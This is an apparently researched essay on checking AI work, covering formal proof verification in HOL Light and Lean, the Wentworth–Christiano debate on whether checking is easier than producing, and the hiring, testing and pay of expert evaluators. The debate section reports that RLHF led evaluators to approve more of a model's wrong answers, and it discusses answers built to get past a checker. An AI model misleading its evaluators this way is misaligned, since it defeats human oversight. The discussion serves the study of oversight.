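A proof checker is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down. The mathematician, or more often these days an AI model, has to write out the whole argument in a formal language. HOL Light, one such checker, starts from three axioms and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by one of ten basic rules of inference. The code that applies these rules is only a few hundred lines long, and specialists have examined it closely.

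The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how much this can change how much work checking takes. The conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. In August 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. According to Cambridge University Press's *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, they had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to verify everything. A University of Pittsburgh news item puts their confidence at 99%. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification from the referees.

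Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof that would bypass referees. The project took an international team about 20 working years and ended in August 2014. Anyone with a laptop can now recheck the main part of the proof in about five hours. The computer calculations need separate checks. The longest takes around 5,000 processor hours, but the team finished it within a week by spreading it over many machines.

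Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors while formalizing the proof. They also changed the proof so much that they could not vouch for the original version, though they did establish that the conjecture is true.

A person still had to confirm that the computer had proved the right thing. The formal statement never mentions density. It concerns balls of radius 1 and says that, for every packing, there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number *N* of ball centres within distance *r* of a fixed point satisfies

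N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

This inequality is Kepler's claim in another form. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and a spherical container of radius *r* has volume 4πr³/3, so *N* balls fill a share N/r³ of the container, ignoring balls that stick out at the edge. Dividing the inequality by r³ shows that this share is at most π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r shrinks towards zero and leaves π/√18, or about 0.74. A mathematician can follow this argument in a few minutes, and the formal definition of a packing takes one more line.

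Hales and colleagues conclude that only a small part of auditing a computer-checked proof needs specialised mathematics. Any trained user of the software can run the proof and check that nobody has added an extra axiom. They cite advice that the auditor should assume malicious intent, because someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the checker. The weakest point they found in their own work was a single statement they had translated by hand from one proof checker's language to another's.

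### What people must still read

A formal statement can be much longer than Kepler's. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are collections of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

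About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Specialists had relied on this literature for decades. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof for the proof checker Lean in 24 days. The Lean version is 43.1 million lines long. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published articles and 34 noteworthy departures from them that needed resolving. The most substantial involved an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to take a different route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

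Lean has checked the steps of the proof, but what it has proved depends on the definitions in the final statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, puts the essential definitions at about 5,600 lines. They include definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib, the expert-maintained library of Lean mathematics. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. At 100 lines an hour, checking all 5,600 lines would take 56 hours. That is a small fraction of the effort of reading 15,000 pages, but it requires an expert who knows both Lean and the groups.

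Buzzard considers the proof itself to be the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and no proof of it could pass. But a proof could still pass if a definition were too broad. For example, if the definition of one infinite family included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but nearly trivial. A human reader would need to look for this sort of error.

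The same post gives an example of a theorem misstated in Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A two-line Lean version looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false and can't be proved, even though Lean accepts it as grammatical. A mathematician who knows Lean would see the problem at once.

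Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous because the proof succeeds. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns of statements whose conditions nothing can satisfy, because any conclusion then follows. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because no such primes exist. AI translators make such errors often enough to matter. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, tested a system that turns competition problems into Lean statements and revises them for both grammar and meaning. With four tries per problem, it produced a grammatical and faithful statement 73.3% of the time, versus 42.0% for an earlier model.

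Checking is also quicker when part of it has been done in advance. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of famous results such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody checking a new proof of one of them has to establish again what the statement means. For other results, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires that a Lean expert be able to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even though models can now write the proofs.

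A reader may also assume that a computer has checked more than it has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the paper's main theorem doesn't appear in the code. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

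Even when the Lean code proves the main theorem, its argument may differ from the one in the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. A mathematician can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but has to check any step of the written version separately before reusing it.

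Outside mathematics, checking the steps of an answer is usually less helpful for judging whether it answers the question correctly. For example, a spreadsheet can confirm that a home-office tax deduction for 300 square feet at five dollars per square foot comes to $1,500, but the answer is still wrong if the person asking is an employee who can't claim the deduction.

### Is checking easier than producing?

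Plans to hand difficult work to AI often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea for NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that we can conclude little from this about work in general, because it covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

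It can be hard to check what even a short program will do. A student could take a few minutes to write one that tries every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* above 2, and stops if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Proving that the program never stops would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that a person who delegates work doesn't have to judge every program that anyone might write. If an answer is unclear, they can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings a pile that is barely over six inches, you can ask for more sand instead of measuring it precisely. In the same way, a customer who wanted a program that stops could refuse the one about Fermat without knowing whether it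 qualifies.

Another example from the discussion of Wentworth's argument, the product of two primes, shows why it helps to ask for the factors along with the answer. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633. To decide whether 8,633 is the product of exactly two primes, a checker who sees only that number can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and reaches the first factor at the twenty-fourth prime. If the producer also supplies 89 and 97, the checker needs only one multiplication and a few short divisions to confirm that both are prime. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but trying every smaller prime would take longer than the age of the universe.

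Asking for the factors also protects the checker from a false claim. The number 8,631 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 137, so even a persuasive person who claims it is the product of two primes cannot name them. A checker who can insist on evidence of this kind needs far less skill than whoever produced the answer. In professional work, the nearest equivalent is a memo that quotes the statute behind each conclusion, although a lawyer may still have to judge whether the statute applies.

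Wentworth answered that the trouble starts when the producer is, in effect, trying to get past the checker. An answer can then look clear and be wrong, and the checker has no reason to send it back. Training can push a model toward such answers without anybody intending it. For example, the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. Refusing unclear answers would not have helped them much, since the answers they approved presumably seemed clear enough, and it would not have helped the person who liked the answer about the home office either. Sending unclear work back is a good policy for someone who can tell a clear answer from one that only seems clear, which in tax or acoustics takes some knowledge of the field.

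### Finding a flaw and ruling flaws out

Much of the disagreement is about how reliably a checker has to catch bad work. Christiano argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that few people would think themselves competent to review a paper if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano responded that nobody would then dare to write one either, and that delegation only needs a reasonable chance of catching bad work.

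How reliably a check must catch errors depends on how the answers will be used. A developer collecting thousands of labels can tolerate some missed errors if they don't all favour the same kind of answer, but a hospital about to adopt a dosing table can tolerate very few.

Confirming a flaw takes much less work than establishing that there are none. If someone points out that clause 14 of a 200-clause contract allows termination without notice while clause 31 requires 90 days' notice, a reader can compare the two in a couple of minutes. To rule out every such conflict, the reader would have to compare 19,900 pairs of clauses, which would take more than 330 hours at a minute each. Experienced lawyers don't compare every pair, because they know which clauses tend to conflict. This knowledge is a large part of their value to a client, but it helps less with mistakes that people rarely make.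 The scientists who overlooked invented references had the same difficulty.

Adding reviewers helps up to a point. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 70% chance of noticing a particular flaw, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But reviewers with the same training are not independent, and they will all miss a kind of flaw that none of them has learned to look for.

Christiano accepted that it is much harder to verify that an arbitrary piece of software is secure than to write secure software. The defender has to search the whole program, because an attacker can hide a weakness anywhere in it. Christiano's solution was to have AI systems do the searching, since a person can usually confirm a weakness once somebody has pointed it out. One participant in the discussion noted that when the AI stops reporting faults, the person still has to decide whether that means there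 are none.

Christiano asked for an example of a weakness that is hard to recognise even after someone has explained it. Christiano also reported that some entries to a contest for deceptive programs were easy for laypeople to understand once the trick was pointed out. Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little, because people wouldn't notice the cases that fooled them. Wentworth mentioned jury trials as a possible sign that such cases exist, since one lawyer may expose a hole in the other's argument and the jurors still can't tell who is right. This is weak evidence, because juries can go wrong for other reasons.

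Wentworth shows that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Certifying an answer from a source that has learned to win approval may take as much expertise as writing it, or more. Christiano makes a good case that a checker can manage with less expertise if they can refuse work and demand evidence, and only have to assess specific criticisms.

How much less work checking takes depends on the field. Christiano's view holds up well in software, because a person who doubts that a weakness is real can watch someone use it to break in. A client who hears that clauses 14 and 31 of a contract conflict has no such test. The other side's lawyer may say that clause 14 covers only emergencies, and then a third lawyer or a court has to decide which reading is right.

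## How are expert evaluators found, tested and kept?

When only a lawyer can judge which reading of a contract is right, the developer has to find a lawyer. Developers often leave this to data vendors, which recruit experts, verify their expertise, train them for the task and check their work. Confidentiality agreements cover much of the work, so the fullest accounts come from workers who have spoken to reporters and from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

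### From the advert to the first task

Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who write or judge training data for the article *你可能會是下個目標* ("You could be the next target"). The article is the English original of the feature by 科技迷M, and the former journalist who worked for Mercor is called Katya in it.

Katya clicked on a LinkedIn advert for copywriting work and landed on a Mercor page that asked her to talk on camera to an AI interviewer called Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and did the interview. Melvin asked specific questions about her résumé. Mercor built its AI interviewer in 2023, when its business was matching programmers with companies. Contrary Research describes the interviews as structured 20-minute video assessments.

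Some weeks later, Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing model answers and rubrics, which other workers reviewed. Her next project left little time for training. The offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory video call.

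An interview can show that a candidate talks sensibly about chemistry, but it can't confirm the degree on their résumé. Handshake, which began as a job site for students, can check more easily because it often knows where its 30 million users studied, what they studied and where they went to work. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, said that 89% of the experts on its AI projects in a recent month came from its own network, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) ("A campus recruitment site adds a $1 billion AI training business in a year"). Competitors have to advertise for accountants and engineers on sites such as TikTok and Instagram. Handshake's records are probably more useful for checking recent graduates, who make up much of its network, than for checking a surgeon with 20 years of practice.

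Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month* advertises the Handshake work to master's students, doctoral students and postdocs. The work usually takes 6 to 10 hours a week and requires no background in AI, since the company trains people after hiring them. Another vendor, Labelbox, says that candidates who pass its AI interview and screening then do a trial of real feedback tasks, which shows whether they can give a model precise and useful corrections.

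Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. About 30,000 people work on the platform each week, well under 1% of the network, so the five million are mostly people Mercor could call on.

Experts who get work may never judge an answer directly. Some write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some use the finished rubrics to score a model. Mercor also has teams of bankers or lawyers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents, such as a mining firm's plans to enter the data-centre business. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with a rubric for each task.

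### How OpenAI chose and used experts for GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people who had done each job for at least four years (14 on average) and had a record of recognition, promotion and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks, and every occupation had at least five qualified people.

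A task went through these steps:

1. An expert based a task on their own professional work. It consisted of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product, such as a legal memo or a sales forecast.
2. An OpenAI model looked for obvious problems, such as missing files or a task that would take only five minutes. The expert could overrule it.
3. At least three people reviewed the task. A generalist checked it against the project's requirements, someone in the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it, and a third reviewer sent it back with comments until it was good enough. The average task had five reviews.
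4. AI models attempted the task.
5. Another expert in the occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them, and explained the ranking in writing.

OpenAI used this last step on 220 tasks, which it also released publicly. It ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, or 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average. At that speed, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours, although experts who had already graded a task or ranked several results together would have been quicker.

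At first, OpenAI's researchers read every task to find the experts who consistently wrote good ones. They trained those people as reviewers and later promoted the best to lead reviewers, who found and trained new reviewers. The researchers kept checking samples of what the reviewers had approved.

These experts were carefully selected, but mostly for their ability to write good tasks. For the grading, Patwardhan and colleagues say only that they brought in additional experts from each occupation, and they don't describe any test of those experts' accuracy. There is some evidence that the results depended on who did the grading. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's, 23% of their ratings put the model's version ahead.

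The graders may also have guessed which model they were judging. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style alone. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Claude Opus 4.1 still ranked first, ahead of OpenAI's own models, matching or beating the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

### Testing whether an expert can judge

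A credential shows that someone has learned a field and perhaps that they do the job well. Judging a model's work also takes patience, a willingness to follow the developer's criteria and some knowledge of how models go wrong. The experienced scientists who overlooked invented references had excellent credentials. Management experience, which GDPval asked for, may be the most relevant credential because part of a manager's job is finding faults in other people's work. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead tested how well contractors judged answers and did not require knowledge of any field.

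A vendor can measure an evaluator's judging skill by mixing in items whose correct verdicts it already knows and counting how many the evaluator gets right. A short test of this kind is less informative than it looks. In the table, the pass mark is 80%, and the hours are based on each item taking as long as a first GDPval comparison.

| Planted questions | Chance that a 90%-accurate evaluator passes | Chance that a 70%-accurate evaluator passes | Time needed |
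|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 24% | 36 hours |
| 100 | Over 99% | 2% | 182 hours |

Someone who is guessing would pass a twenty-question test less than 1% of the time, but almost a quarter of mediocre evaluators would pass it. When a task takes ten seconds, the vendor can plant a hundred questions instead. For expert work, even the twenty-question test takes 36 hours, which is four to six weeks for a doctoral student working the hours in Howard University's notice.

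Planted items also need answers that specialists agree on, because otherwise they penalise evaluators for reasonable views. The vendor will therefore tend to choose clear cases, and people can do well on those without being much use on contested ones. A cheaper approach is to add an error to sound work, for example by changing one dose in a treatment plan, and see whether the evaluator notices. Nobody can dispute that the new dose is wrong, but the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to insert.

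Repeated items measure something different. The vendor shows an evaluator the same pair of answers twice, some weeks apart and perhaps in the opposite order, and checks whether the verdict changes. If the evaluator is right with probability *p* each time and the mistakes are random, the two verdicts match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If mistakes are random, an evaluator who judges the same answer right or wrong on two occasions will give matching verdicts 82% of the time if they are 90% accurate, and 58% of the time if they are 70% accurate. Inconsistency is a sign of carelessness or a vague standard, but consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy because mistakes often aren't random. A tax adviser who wrongly believes that employees can deduct a home office will pick the same wrong answer every time. Long tasks are also hard to repeat, since a lawyer who spent two hours on a memo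 will probably remember what they decided.

With expert work, it is often more practical to have a second expert read the first one's reasons, as GDPval's written explanations would allow. A reviewer can tell from a sentence or two of explanation that a grader misread the request, but not from a ranking alone.

### Stopped projects and monitored hours

Two days after Katya started her first project, Mercor paused it, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. "No warning, no security, nothing," she told Dzieza. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.

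A much larger project ended in November 2025. Business Insider reported that Mercor had told thousands of people their work on Musen, a project for Meta, was ending because its scope had changed. Many had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them similar work on a project called Nova for about a quarter less pay. Workers told Dzieza that the job was identical, and that the new Slack workspace had no help channel and no way to message colleagues. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong, according to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a summary of the Business Insider report.

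Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew as a project went on, while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits. On Katya's second project, work was so scarce that people dropped whatever they were doing when a batch arrived and raced to finish tasks before the batch ran out.

Software called Insightful tracked Mercor workers' time to the second. If a worker stopped typing for a few minutes, it asked whether they had been working, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, saw people mention on Slack that a difficult task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. He began switching the software off while he read instructions, and again when he reached the time limit, so that he could finish the task unpaid.

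The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, but the records won't be accurate if the system leads people to hide their hours. If many workers did what Chris did, Mercor's records would understate how long tasks took, and managers who set targets from those records would set them too low.

Workers also complained about inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions. When Chris's colleagues asked for guidance, they might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment". Poor guidance harms the labels as well as morale. Clearer rules greatly improved agreement among the doctoral students who labelled political texts, and those students could discuss the rules with one another.

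Foody said on a podcast that treating excellent people very well matters more than anything else in this market, and people who joined Mercor early on told Dzieza that the company treated them well. Former managers at data companies said that good treatment is common at first, but conditions get worse as vendors compete for a few very large contracts. Dzieza's interviewees may be unhappier than most. Most of them asked to use false names because they feared retaliation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes well-paid but precarious work, done by laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates and people with full-time jobs who want extra income.

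### Labels that no expert wrote

All the data vendors forbid workers to use AI, but some workers use it anyway. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who had to invent inventory-dashboard requests that a model could not handle. Mercor cut the time allowed for each request from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for them, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human.

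In her case, the result may still have been useful, because anyone could run the request and see whether the model failed. A judgement is harder to check. If a lawyer pastes two memos into a chatbot and submits its choice, the developer is unknowingly paying a lawyer for a chatbot's opinion. Any mistake the chatbot shares with the model under test will then pass as correct.

Subcontracted work may never reach an expert. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data") follows an order from an unnamed AI company in Beijing for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The company budgeted 50 yuan (about $7) per item. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, and a second firm passed it on at 12 to 15. The students at low-ranked colleges who ended up doing it got 1.5 to 3 yuan.

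The buyer typically checked only 3% to 5% of such an order, so the contractors did the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer checks the beginning of the batch. If the buyer picked just ten items at random, the chance that all ten would come from the careful 5% is about one in ten trillion. Random checks cost little and protect against this kind of fraud, as long as the checker knows enough law or medicine to recognise a bad item.

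Huxiu's account relies partly on another Chinese outlet and on unnamed insiders, so the order may not be typical. Huxiu also reports that large Chinese developers have started to test each vendor's data by training a model on it and seeing whether the model improves, and that they permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. This test doesn't identify which labels are bad, and sometimes one company finds a batch useful while another finds the same batch useless.

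### Secrecy and the Mercor breach

Katya's managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client" and didn't tell her what the project was for. Workers who find out who the client is aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. When they discuss projects on public forums, some replace a project's code name with another, so Raven becomes Poe.

Developers have a commercial reason for this secrecy, since competitors could learn from a set of rubrics and difficult tasks what a model can't yet do and how its developer is trying to fix it. But the secrecy can make judging harder. A doctor grading an answer about chest pain should know whether it is meant for a patient or another doctor, because a good answer for one may be useless or dangerous for the other.

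In spring 2026, a breach at Mercor put the secrets at risk anyway. Attackers had put code that steals passwords and other credentials into LiteLLM, an open-source tool many companies use to connect their software to AI models. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive data about the company and its users. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, and that it had acted to contain the incident and hired outside investigators. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it was selling about four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*.

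Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after a breach, and some people working on them could not log hours. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the attackers had obtained its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating, and that a class action lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people. Vendors that interview people on camera, check their backgrounds and monitor their computers hold a lot of personal information, so workers bear much of the risk of a breach.

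In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still reported that the breach had cost Mercor its work with Meta, but listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. By November, investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its value before the breach.

### Freelancers or full-time staff

A company that employs its evaluators can avoid some of these problems. It can tell them what a project is for, and it has time to find out how well they judge. A full-time employee could finish the 36-hour test in a week, and the employer would benefit from the result for years. A vendor that tests a freelancer as thoroughly may lose them when the project ends.

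Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time, according to a summary at the top of Huxiu's article on the data industry. The company confirms in an advert for recruiters that it uses full-time experts as well as contractors and fellows, but gives no number.

Freelance pools are better at covering many fields. GDPval needed at least five qualified people in each of 44 occupations, and few companies have enough work to keep five pharmacists and five property managers busy all year. Freelancers who still practise also keep up with their field. A tax adviser who leaves practice to grade answers full time has to make an effort to follow changes in the law.

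Some developers have their own researchers do part of the work. Huxiu reports that at one Chinese AI company, whole research teams label data while they wait for computer chips. It attributes the quality of ByteDance's video data largely to senior people who worked on it themselves. An insider told Huxiu that ByteDance had not managed the same with its language models because nobody wanted to lead the effort. At many large Chinese technology companies, researchers who publish papers or design new models get promoted, while those who work on data find it hard to prove what they contributed.

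## What does one expert judgement cost?

Freelancers and full-time staff produce different bills, but the same few quantities determine both:

cost = (N × j × h × w) / s + F

*N* is the number of outputs, *j* the number of judges per output, *h* the hours per judgement and *w* the hourly pay. *F* is the fixed cost of recruiting, testing and training the experts, and *s* is the share of the price that reaches them.

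Suppose a lawyer who earns $400 an hour spends half an hour on a memo. The lawyer receives $200, and if the vendor passes on two thirds of its price, the developer pays $300. That share is realistic, since the research firm Sacra reports that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. A developer that hires experts directly avoids the vendor's charge but has to find and check them itself, so *s* is closer to 1 and *F* is higher.

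### Pay by profession

Most of the rates in the table below are upper limits. PYMNTS took the figures for lawyers, physicists and engineers from a Bloomberg report on job adverts in October 2026. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites the oncologist figure from earlier research, and the newsletter Ben's Bites took the radiologist figure from a Financial Times profile of Mercor. The last row comes from Mercor's listings.

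| Expert | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Oncologist | Up to $500 |
| Civil rights lawyer | Up to $400 |
| Radiologist | Up to $375 |
| Condensed matter physicist | Up to $170 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 |
| Biologist or social scientist with a doctorate | $60–70 |

The top rate may be higher than $500 an hour. The headline of Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (2026) ("$1,000 an hour: why do the people in these jobs fear the future?") gives twice that.

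Average pay is much lower. Mercor puts its average at $90 an hour, while EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports $110 for October 2026. According to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the median was $50 across the 3,262 advertised rates a job board had collected by December. These include rates for work such as transcription, which needs no professional knowledge. Adverts also don't show how many paid hours people get. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week.

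Pay varies partly because experts differ in what they can earn elsewhere. An oncologist or a lawyer could spend the same hour on a paying patient or client, so a data vendor has to offer comparable pay. Many of the workers Bianet describes have weaker alternatives. They include recent graduates with advanced degrees who face what it calls a "brutal job market".

Pay also depends on how scarce the expertise is, and a doctorate does not guarantee scarcity. The blogger gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, quotes a Mercor advert that offered basketball experts, including avid fans, $45 to $70 an hour to judge an AI's commentary on games. Biologists with laboratory experience could get $60 to $80. When thousands of people can do a job, the vendor can cut the rate, as Mercor did when it moved workers from the Musen project at $21 an hour to Nova at $16.

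Urgency probably raises pay as well, though adverts rarely include a deadline. A developer who needs 50 cardiologists before a release next month has to attract people who are already busy, while one with six months could wait for those with spare time.

The same kind of work can also pay very differently from one platform to another. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for law ranges from $20 an hour on one platform to $141 on another, and for medicine from $37 to $180. Some of this gap exists because platforms recruit in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The categories are broad, so a paralegal and a senior litigator may both count as law. Still, a developer who budgets from a single advert could be wrong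 by a factor of four.

The highest rates have risen quickly. In July 2025, Labelbox reported in *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* that its experts earned an average of $50 to $75 an hour, and predicted that elite experts would earn $150 to $250 within 18 months. By October 2026, adverts for civil rights lawyers offered well over $250 an hour.

### The cost of testing a model and of training one

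GDPval, with three expert judgements on each of a model's 660 pieces of work, shows what these rates mean for a whole project. At an hour per judgement, that is 1,980 hours. If the experts earn $100 an hour, close to Mercor's average, and receive two thirds of the price, the developer pays $150 an hour:

(660 × 3 × 1 × $100) / (2/3) = $297,000

This is the cost of testing one model, excluding fixed costs. It depends heavily on the assumption that each task takes an hour to grade. At the 109 minutes that experts needed for a task they had not graded before, the cost would be about $540,000. The vendor's share makes less difference. The original figure would become $330,000 if experts received 60% of the price, or $283,000 if they received 70%.

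Training needs many more labels, though each may need only one judge. On the same terms, 100,000 labels cost

(100,000 × 1 × 1 × $100) / (2/3) = $15 million

An expert who could compare two short answers in two minutes would cost $5 per label, so the same 100,000 labels would cost $500,000. Whether a label takes minutes or hours often affects the cost more than whether the expert earns $100 or $200 an hour.

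The fixed cost of testing experts can exceed the cost of the judging. Suppose five experts in each of GDPval's 44 occupations share the work, so that each of the 220 makes only nine judgements. If the developer first gives each expert a test with 20 planted questions, at an hour per question, the tests cost $660,000, which is more than twice the price of the grading and adds $333 to every judgement. If the same experts graded ten models, the tests would add only $33 per judgement, which is a good reason to keep a panel together.

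### What researchers have paid

The most detailed public comparison of costs comes from translation. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to mark every error in 600 English-to-Russian translations and rate its severity. Each text was marked by three professional translators and also by assessors, who were Russian speakers with good English but did not need translation training. The researchers scaled up the hours people had spent to estimate the cost of judging 10,000 texts once.

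The table also compares each judge's verdicts with those of two professionals. The first row compares the third professional with the other two.

| Judge | Cost per 10,000 texts | Serious errors found | Same choice of better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | $48,920 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Assessor, seeing two translations side by side | $6,500 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Assessor, seeing one at a time | $6,865 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
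| Three models, with their reports merged by a model | $1,720 | 82.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 alone, seeing one at a time | $85 | 74.7% | 67.0% |

The professionals cost about seven and a half times as much as the assessors who saw two translations together. The professionals spent about 21 minutes on each text, compared with 10 for the assessors, and the totals imply hourly pay of about $14 and $4 respectively. According to the paper's ethics statement, however, professionals earned only about double, so the totals may include something besides wages. At the $150 an hour used for GDPval, the professionals' 3,542 hours would cost about $531,000, or eleven times the study's figure. A translation project can recruit wherever people speak the two languages, but a test of US tax law mostly needs people who have practised in the United States.

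Half of the texts took professionals 14 minutes or less, but some took much longer, so the average was 21 minutes. A developer who budgeted for 14 minutes per text would run out of money after about two thirds of them.

The three-model system cost one twenty-eighth as much as the professionals and found more of the serious errors, but it agreed with professionals about which translation was better less often than they agreed with each other. The $1,720 covers only the charge for using the models. Popov and colleagues also needed 1,800 judgements by professionals to measure how good the system was, and these would cost about $8,800 at the study's rate. A developer would have to repeat some of that work for a new language or a new kind of text.

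The human totals also leave out recruitment and training. The 35 professionals had to pass an editing test and an interview, then learn the marking scheme. Each spent about 18 hours judging texts, so six paid hours of selection and training per person would have added a third to the cost.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) spent a similar sum on preparing questions for *LLMEval-Fair*, a benchmark made from Chinese university exam questions. They paid 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean the questions. Two people checked each of the 78,009 questions in the original collection, so the cost was about 62 cents per question, or 31 cents per check. Many of the annotators were graduate students, and an exam question is usually short. This money didn't cover judging models, so the team set aside another $10,000 for people to grade the answers of 13 models, and 18 experts took part.

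A label from a highly paid expert can still be cheap if it takes little time. In a worked example on medical texts, Unell and colleagues assume that a label takes five minutes at $500 an hour, or about $42. That is less than a third of the $150 assumed for a GDPval judgement, despite the much higher hourly rate. If an oncologist took three hours to assess a cancer case at the same rate, one label would cost $1,500.

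### A budget for each action

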